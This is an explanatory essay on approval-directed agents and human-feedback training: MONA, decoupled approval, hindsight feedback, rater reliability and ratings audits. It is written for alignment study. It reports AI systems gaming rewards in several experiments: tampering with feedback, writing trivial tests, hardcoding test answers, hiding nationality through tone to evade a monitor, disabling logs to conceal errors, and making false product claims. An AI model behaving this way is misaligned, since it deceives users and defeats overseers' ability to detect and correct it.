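A goal-directed agent predicts what each action would lead to and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. In 2014 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the paper behind the simulated backflip, proposed an alternative. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents it through an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

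$$\text{goal-directed: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{value of outcome} \mid a] \qquad \text{approval-directed: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{Hugh's rating of } a]$$

Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts how he would rate it. One overseer can therefore supervise many agents, and the predicted ratings can reflect hours of thought, which nobody could spend on every decision. Such a rating should be closer to V than a quick thumbs-up, but Arthur still needs some evidence to predict it from.

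Christiano proposes this mainly because he expects mistakes to do less damage. Suppose a developer tells a goal-directed agent to maximise the number of satisfied customers and forgets to mention honesty. The agent has a reason to deceive customers, and also to hide this from the developer, who would otherwise correct the goal. An approval-directed agent would predict that its overseer would disapprove of the deception, even without a rule against it. A careless overseer would still cause problems, but Christiano expects them to be milder. If the overseer rates actions superficially, the agent will work half-heartedly, and the overseer can notice this and fix it. The agent will also shut down when told to if the overseer would approve of that, even if it predicts better results from staying on.

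The overseer's job is also easier, because judging an action requires only what the agent knows, while judging outcomes may require a view of what a good future looks like. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the agent's evidence, not find out which one does.

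One objection is that the agent can be no wiser than the judgement it predicts. If Arthur plays chess, it will choose the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano accepts this and suggests strengthening the overseer. Hugh could have software assistants and more time, or could judge the small steps of Arthur's calculation instead of the final move. Earlier approval-directed agents could also help him oversee more capable ones. Christiano was only cautiously optimistic that these measures would make such agents as useful as goal-directed ones.

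Arthur's caution also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best choice 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh should penalise unnecessary caution much less than disaster. If he rates an unnecessary detour 0.999, the expected rating of a detour rises to about 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour.

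Christiano also worried that an agent might need internal goal-directed reasoning to predict approval well. If an agent learns from real ratings, training may also favour actions whose descriptions distort the overseer's judgement.

### A plan that hides the evidence

Suppose a company asks an assistant to copy its customer records to a new database. The assistant first decides whether to keep the error log on. It then copies the records either slowly and reliably, or quickly, which loses some of them. A manager rates the finished job from 1 to 10.

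| First step | Second step | What the manager sees | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the log | Copy slowly | A slow job with no errors | 7 |
| Keep the log | Copy fast | A fast job and a list of lost records | 2 |
| Turn off the log | Copy slowly | A slow job with no log | 6 |
| Turn off the log | Copy fast | A fast job with no sign of errors | 9 |

Training on the final rating teaches the assistant to turn off the log and copy fast. The assistant benefits only from doing both, because either step alone gets less than 7.

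Now suppose the manager rates each step when the assistant proposes it. Keeping the log gets 6 and turning it off gets 3, because a log is useful if something goes wrong. Slow copying gets 7 and fast copying gets 4, because the manager knows fast copying can lose records. An assistant trained to get the best rating for each step separately keeps the log and copies slowly.

This works even if the manager doesn't figure out the plan. If they saw no point in the log and rated both settings 5, the assistant would still gain nothing by turning the log off, because how the job looks at the end no longer affects the rating of the first step.

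The 9 in the table is a reward for a result, or at least for how the result looks. The ratings of proposed steps show how much the manager approves of each action, which depends on what the manager expects to happen. A manager who wrongly thought fast copying was safe might rate it 8, and the assistant would then lose records. But the log would still be on, so the manager could discover the loss.

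Rating each step in advance does not stop an assistant from manipulating later ratings if training adds the ratings up. Suppose the assistant's first step could be to write a memo falsely claiming that fast copying is safe. The manager gives the memo 4, then believes it and gives fast copying 10. The total is 14, compared with 13 for keeping the log and copying slowly. A myopic assistant, which considers only the current step's rating, would not write the memo because keeping the log earns 6. TAMER is myopic in this sense, although its trainers could see an action's results before rating it.

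### Asking about a different action

A myopic learner can still gain from an action that immediately changes its own rating. If a robot bumps the device that records its score and the score goes up, ordinary training makes the robot more likely to bump it again. To prevent this, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the overseer rate a different action from the one the agent carries out.

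In each situation s, the policy π draws two actions independently, with the same probabilities. The agent carries out the first, a, and the overseer rates the second, k. Call the overseer's true approval δ(s, k), and let c be the amount by which the executed action has altered the recorded score. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl[\delta(s,k) + c\bigr]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

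This is the same rule as in COACH, except that it changes the probability of k instead of a. Suppose a robot works half the time and tampers half the time. The overseer's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to any recorded score.

| Action the overseer rates | Score if the robot works | Score if the robot tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
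| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary learner gets a score only for the action it has just taken. It receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The decoupled learner receives an average of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to work. Tampering raises both averages equally, which leaves the true difference of 1 unchanged.

The same holds for any number of actions. Because c depends on a, and the policy draws k independently of a, tampering contributes

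$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] = 0$$

to the average update. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Tampering makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction.

Uesato and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change that feedback by pushing the blocks. A program supplied the overseer's approval, using a network that had learned the task from rewards no agent could alter.

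| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning from rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval did no worse. Most of the improvement came from the change to myopic approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained with myopic approval moved the blocks when they came across them on the way to an apple, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling had a similar but weaker benefit in a second pair of learners, based on Q-learning, where tampering fell from 26% to 12%.

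The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the scores of all actions equally, but persuasion doesn't work that way. If a chatbot convinces users that flattery is honest, their ratings of flattery go up, but their other ratings may not. In the robot example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, and the robot tampers with probability p. The average score is then 10p for tampering and 1 for working, so training favours tampering once p exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still help while such tampering is rare, but they didn't prove it.

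Decoupling would also be awkward in a live product, because a chatbot would send the user one reply and ask for a rating of another. An overseer who rates an action nobody took has to imagine its effects.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a version of step-by-step approval for language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent learns to choose

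$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\right]$$

where $r^I$ is any immediate reward from the task and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer supplies the long view, and training does not pass later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent can still gain by influencing the rating of its current step, but not by influencing later ones. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* treats this as another name for process-based supervision, but researchers also use that term for methods that rate each step and then add up the ratings.

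Training a chatbot on separate ratings of single replies is already myopic, so MONA matters more for agents that take many steps before anyone judges the result, such as coding assistants.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this method in three environments and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both the same reward for each step. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and their tasks had two steps each.

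In the programming environment, the model wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did better on separate tests that covered the problem properly.

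In the loan environment, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to pass the information on through tone. For two otherwise identical applicants, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's, then used that difference to make its decision in the second step. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to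 its performance.

The monitor did not teach the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary training still produced the hidden signal. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results for neural-network agents, those given ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

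### The cost of relying on foresight

That near-perfect result depended on an overseer with perfect foresight, whose estimates the researchers had calculated from a policy that behaved as intended. When they tested a simpler version of the agent and added random errors to the overseer's estimates, the fully myopic agent completed the task less reliably. Letting the agent look some steps ahead for itself could make up for this, but when it looked far enough ahead, it began to block the camera again. A developer with a weak overseer therefore has to choose how much performance to give up for safety.

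A strong agent won't learn to use its best ideas if the overseer can't recognise them as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, top players first took it for a mistake and later called it brilliant. An overseer with ordinary expert judgement would have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. MONA can still produce an agent that outperforms its overseer at a task, because people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of.

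Letting the overseer see what happens after an action can improve foresight, but it can also bring the original problem back. In a loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rated each rewritten application by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, and the model again learned to signal nationality through tone. A forecast can cause the same problem if the forecaster is too good. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the signal without knowing it was there.

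Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose plans people could not evaluate. In early 2025 they did not recommend it for existing systems, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with two models trained on examples. One predicted the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it was part of reward hacking. The reward was the difference between the two. The best run showed no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work. An agent that seldom completes its task has had little chance to exploit an overseer's mistakes, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

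### One persuasive step

None of these methods stops an agent from winning approval with a single bad action. In the programming environment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This required no plan across steps, and a penalty for long code removed the incentive to do it. A flattering reply also wins approval as soon as the user reads it. Many of the manipulative replies in the experiments by Williams and colleagues won approval immediately too, including false claims that a booking had succeeded.

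The protection therefore depends on how much the agent can do in one step. If the database assistant submits a single long script that turns off the log and quickly copies the records, its two-step plan becomes one action, and the manager has to spot the problem while reading the script. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm on its own. But smaller steps require more judgements, and people use coding assistants partly to avoid checking every command.

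Farquhar, Lindner and Shah wrote a post about the paper, also titled *MONA*, and a reader asked whether agents trained this way would just learn to impress the overseer without getting anything done. The team answered that an overseer's ordinary mistakes need not be serious. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, they can approve going back on the next step, and the agent still books the table, a little inefficiently. For such tasks the team would even let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This answer is reasonable for mistakes of inattention, but it doesn't help when the overseer keeps making the same mistake, as people who like flattery do.

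The post also acknowledges that MONA does not rule out harmful plans. Each step in a series could look best to the overseer, and the series could still end badly. An agent rewarded one step at a time may also still plan further ahead. It might acquire long-term goals from other parts of its training and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA does not reward this, but may not prevent it.

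Showing overseers an answer's consequences before they rate it could expose some flattery. Farquhar and colleagues are wary of this because the rating would again depend on the result, so an agent could gain by arranging what the overseer sees.

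## Checking and repairing the feedback signal

MONA restricts what training can reward, but a developer who learns from ordinary users still depends on their reactions. Errors can enter when people give feedback, when software interprets it and when training optimises for it, and staff can miss all of them when they check the result. Fixing one of these stages mostly leaves the errors from the others in place.

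### Helping users say what is wrong

People often give colleagues useful criticism but type "try again" to a chatbot. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users to find out why, and identified four barriers:

- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the task, and the user starts a new chat instead of correcting it.
- Verifiability: checking the answer would take too long, so the user goes by a general impression.
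- Communication: the user can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- Informativeness: the user writes too little for the chatbot to act on.

The team then built FeedbackGPT, an ordinary chat window with added tools that let users comment on a highlighted passage, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel of clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

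| Users' feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity could be due to chance. Some of the extra length may be quoted text, because FeedbackGPT added each highlighted passage to the user's message. Participants rated their productivity and the finished text about the same with both systems. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

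Specific comments leave a program less to infer, but nobody trained a model on these comments, so their value for training is unknown. The tools also did little to make the model's replies more verifiable. In both conditions, about half of the replies contained claims without checkable support, and a precise comment about tone doesn't correct a false claim that the user hasn't noticed.

### Asking after the consequences are known

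Users notice some mistakes only when they act on an answer. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback given at that stage, using simulated results. Letting people suffer the results of bad advice would be slow and unethical, so a language model simulates what would happen next, and the user or a simulated user gives feedback after seeing it.

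The main test was a simulated shop where only the chatbot could see the full product details. Each customer needed one feature and wanted to pay as little as possible. Suppose two televisions can play 3D films, and one costs $1,475 and the other $1,807. A customer who needs 3D scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.82, the ratio of the two prices, for buying the more expensive one. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television without 3D scores −1.

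A large model played the customers and chose which of two shops had served it better, either straight after the conversation or after learning whether its purchase had the feature it needed. Liang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on these choices. With immediate feedback, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true score fell to −0.71, because the small model had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true score was 0.18.

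They also recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained versions of a newer model, Llama 3 8B.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by their immediate ratings would have thought them equally good.

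Hindsight works here because the simulated result depends on which product the customer bought, not on how the chatbot described it, so a false description can't improve the result. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. When the small model simulated the results itself, less accurately than the large one, the true score still reached 0.12.

But simulating a purchase is easy because the program has a list of each product's features. No such list exists for someone deciding whether to leave a job. If the simulator wrongly predicts that resignations will go well, the chatbot will learn to recommend resigning, even though its choice of words can't cause that error.

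Feedback given in hindsight also misses whatever the simulation doesn't show. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The customer learned afterwards that the purchase met the requirement, but not that the cheaper model did too. Revealing every product's details would expose this omission.

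### Telling thanks from approval

A sincere reply from a user can still mislead the program that reads it. *Learning through Discernment* followed small models that trained every night on their own work, to see how long they kept improving. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop, and a judge decided which attempts the model should learn from. The simulated users complained, praised, gave vague answers or politely gave up. The table shows scores out of 100 on separate test tasks. Each method was run five times in each experiment, and the models' starting score was about 13.

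| How the judge chose attempts to learn from | Score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| By the true outcome | 62–63 on average |
| By the model's own judgement, after it had read the user's reply | 15–19 on average |
| By a separate model's score for the user's reply | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0–3 in three |
| The same, but only if the reply was a clear verdict on the result | 53–60 in four runs, 0 in one |

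The three failures in the third row happened on the first night. Each model was trained on one to three attempts in which it bought nothing and the user thanked it for trying. So few attempts passed the judge that night that one bad example could make up most of the training data.

When the judge first checked whether a reply was a verdict at all, the share of give-ups and polite complaints it mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0% on recorded replies. The stricter judge also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. It passed only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that knew the true outcome. By day 60, the four good runs had sunk to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had succeeded. They may have sunk because they had too few examples, but the experiment didn't test this.

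A second set of experiments used customer-service tasks in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline.

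These models were tiny, and in the shop they learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of searching until they ran out of steps. The limit in the customer-service tasks is more general, because a model can't learn a fact from a user's reply if the user never knew it, however the reply is interpreted. Filtering can also backfire, as it did with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

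### How far to trust each rater

A developer can also decide whose feedback to trust. When several people judge the same replies, a program can estimate each person's reliability without knowing the right answers. It estimates the answers, measures how often each rater agrees with them, and then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who agreed more often. It repeats this until the estimates stop changing.

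Suppose rater j is right with probability $q_j$ and the raters make their mistakes independently. If A and B start out equally likely to be the better reply, the odds that it is A are

$$\prod_{j \text{ chose } A}\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}\;\times\prod_{j \text{ chose } B}\frac{1-q_j}{q_j}$$

A vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is correct by 9. Five matching votes from raters who are each right 60% of the time multiply those odds by only 7.6 in total, so the program chooses the first rater's answer when the other five disagree with it.

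Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used a method of this kind on 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. Their method also gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. Adding it to DPO raised one model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered another's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. Dropping ties removes noise, but could also remove cases where two groups of users want different things.

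Chatbot users seldom judge the same reply as anyone else. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around this by showing each user one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Users who choose at random will pick the stronger model half the time, and attentive users will pick it more often. If careful users would prefer the stronger model with probability μ, and a user's attentiveness η runs from 0 to 1, the user picks the stronger model with probability

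$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12)$$

In tests with 400 simulated users, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both replies came from the same model, filtering made no difference. A real user might have a good reason to prefer the weaker model, such as its simpler explanations, but the program would count that preference as inattention.

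The formula also shows why clicks alone can't establish a user's reliability. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive when that model is only slightly better (η = 1, μ = 0.6), or barely attentive when it is always better (η = 0.2, μ = 1). More clicks can't distinguish these cases, so Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ.

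Having many raters for each reply doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias. Suppose four raters usually agree about which replies are correct, and a fifth usually disagrees with them. The four might be right 90% of the time and the fifth 10%. Or the four might all fall for the same flattering errors and be right 10% of the time, while the fifth is right 90%. Swapping "correct" and "wrong" turns each rater's accuracy $q_j$ into $1-q_j$ and leaves the probability of every pattern of votes unchanged, so the two explanations fit the votes equally well.

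When raters disagree, programs usually treat the majority as right. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), for example, assumes that at least 51% of the crowd shares an understanding of what the agent should do. This is reasonable for careless mistakes, which differ from person to person, but not for biases that most people share, such as a liking for flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that working conditions may bias many raters at once, even if each is normally reliable.

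Ratings with only two options, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, make the estimates less certain still. *REALM* (2026) ranked annotators correctly in all 15 of its tests without seeing any right answers. But on one two-option task, it estimated its best annotator's reliability at 0.28 when the true figure was 0.9.

### Limiting what approval can buy

Developers usually combine rewards in a weighted sum, as Meta did when it gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. A weighted sum lets high approval make up for poor quality. Developers can instead count approval only when a separate quality score reaches a threshold, much as Han and colleagues suggested for hearts.

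In this invented example, a user has made a factual mistake. Quality and approval run from 0 to 1, approval has a weight of 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8.

| Reply | Quality score | Predicted approval | Weighted sum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Kind correction | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive agreement | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.70 |

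The weighted sum ranks agreeing with the mistake first, while the threshold rule puts the kind correction first whatever the weight on approval. Cutting that weight to 0.3 would make the weighted sum put the kind correction first too, but a more popular falsehood might need an even lower weight.

The threshold rule depends heavily on the quality score. If the scoring program overrates the persuasive reply by 0.1, that reply reaches the threshold, gets full credit for its popularity and wins with 1.28. Under this rule, training tends to find replies that pass because of scoring errors near the threshold. On questions so hard that no reply passes, approval doesn't count, even when it could help choose between two honest attempts.

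Early stopping ends training before the damage outweighs the gains, without changing the reward. In the year-long runs of *Learning through Discernment*, the score of a model that judged its own work after hearing from the user rose from 15 to 52 by about day 6, then fell back to 15 by day 14. Stopping at the peak would have kept the improvement, but a developer needs a trustworthy test to find the peak. Early stopping also doesn't raise the peak, and neither did the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

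In the simulated shop, by contrast, training on immediate feedback had no good stopping point. Liang and colleagues found that the true score fell as satisfaction rose. Reinforcement learning on fresh replies ended with a true score of −0.71, lower than the −0.51 from DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. Early stopping helps when a signal is useful at first but becomes misleading with further optimisation. When the signal favours the wrong reply from the start, stopping early only reduces the harm, and the developer has to change the reward.

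### An invented audit

To find out which kind of signal they have, developers can ask experts to check replies that users have already rated. Suppose a company does this with 500 replies. All the numbers below are invented.

| Experts' verdict | Replies | Thumbs-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and welcome | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Correct but unwelcome | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Wrong but agreeable | 100 | 78 | 78% |
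| All replies | 500 | 410 | 82% |

When the truth is unwelcome, a wrong answer in these ratings is 16 percentage points more likely to get a thumbs-up than a correct one. Suppose a chatbot gives an unwelcome truth and an agreeable wrong answer equally often, and its reward is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. Training it with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 would raise the share of wrong answers from 50% to 83%.

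The overall approval rate of 82% hides this because most replies are both correct and welcome. Approval can even rise as the chatbot gets worse. If a new version replaced every correct but unwelcome reply with a wrong but agreeable one, approval would rise to 85% while accuracy fell from 80% to 60%.

A standard correction can turn an approval rate into an estimate of accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it for automatic judges, and for thumbs-ups it becomes

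$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{approval of all replies} - \text{approval of wrong replies}}{\text{approval of correct replies} - \text{approval of wrong replies}}$$

In the audit, users approved of 83% of correct replies and 78% of wrong ones, so the formula correctly gives 0.04/0.05, or 80%. But the denominator is so small that a one-point change in the overall approval rate moves the estimate by 20 points. For the new version, the formula gives an accuracy of 144% because it still uses the old approval rate of 83% for correct replies. Users approve of 90% of the new version's correct replies, which no longer include unwelcome truths.

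Impossible results occur in practice too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected its error rates in this way. Where it had only three checked examples of one kind, three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Checking more examples would make such estimates more precise, but *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that this wouldn't show whether the estimates apply to other data.

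The company would need to know several more things before training on these ratings, including the size of the gap more precisely. With 100 replies of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3.5 to 28.5 points. Narrowing the interval to within five points either side of the estimate would take about 630 replies of each kind.

The unwelcome truths and agreeable errors were also answers to different questions. People who ask about a medical test may rate more harshly than people who ask about grammar, whatever the answer. The company could ask volunteers to rate correct and wrong answers to the same questions, then tell them which were wrong.

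Experts should also check replies that nobody rated, since the people who rate replies are a small and unusual group. The experts shouldn't see users' ratings while they work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed an automatic judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. The company should also break the results down by topic and type of user, because an average can hide a small group of users who reward harmful answers.

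If the gap persists, the ratings could still help choose between replies that have passed a separate check for correctness. Some faults won't fit any of the experts' categories, so a company also needs a rule like the one OpenAI adopted, which lets qualitative concerns block a release.

Experts can't check every reply, but a small checked sample can correct a large unchecked one. The developer compares non-expert labels with experts' labels on the same replies, estimates the average error and subtracts it from the remaining non-expert labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of an unbiased correction generally can't shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of expert labels, however many non-expert labels the developer adds. Halving the margin of error therefore takes about four times as many expert labels.

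The paper's own method allows a little bias to reduce random error. It relies more on the cheap labels when they seem accurate and more on the experts when they don't. The cheap labels in the paper's experiments came from language models. Users' ratings would be harder to correct. Each update changes the replies users see and can change how their ratings go wrong, so the company would have to repeat the audit on each new version.
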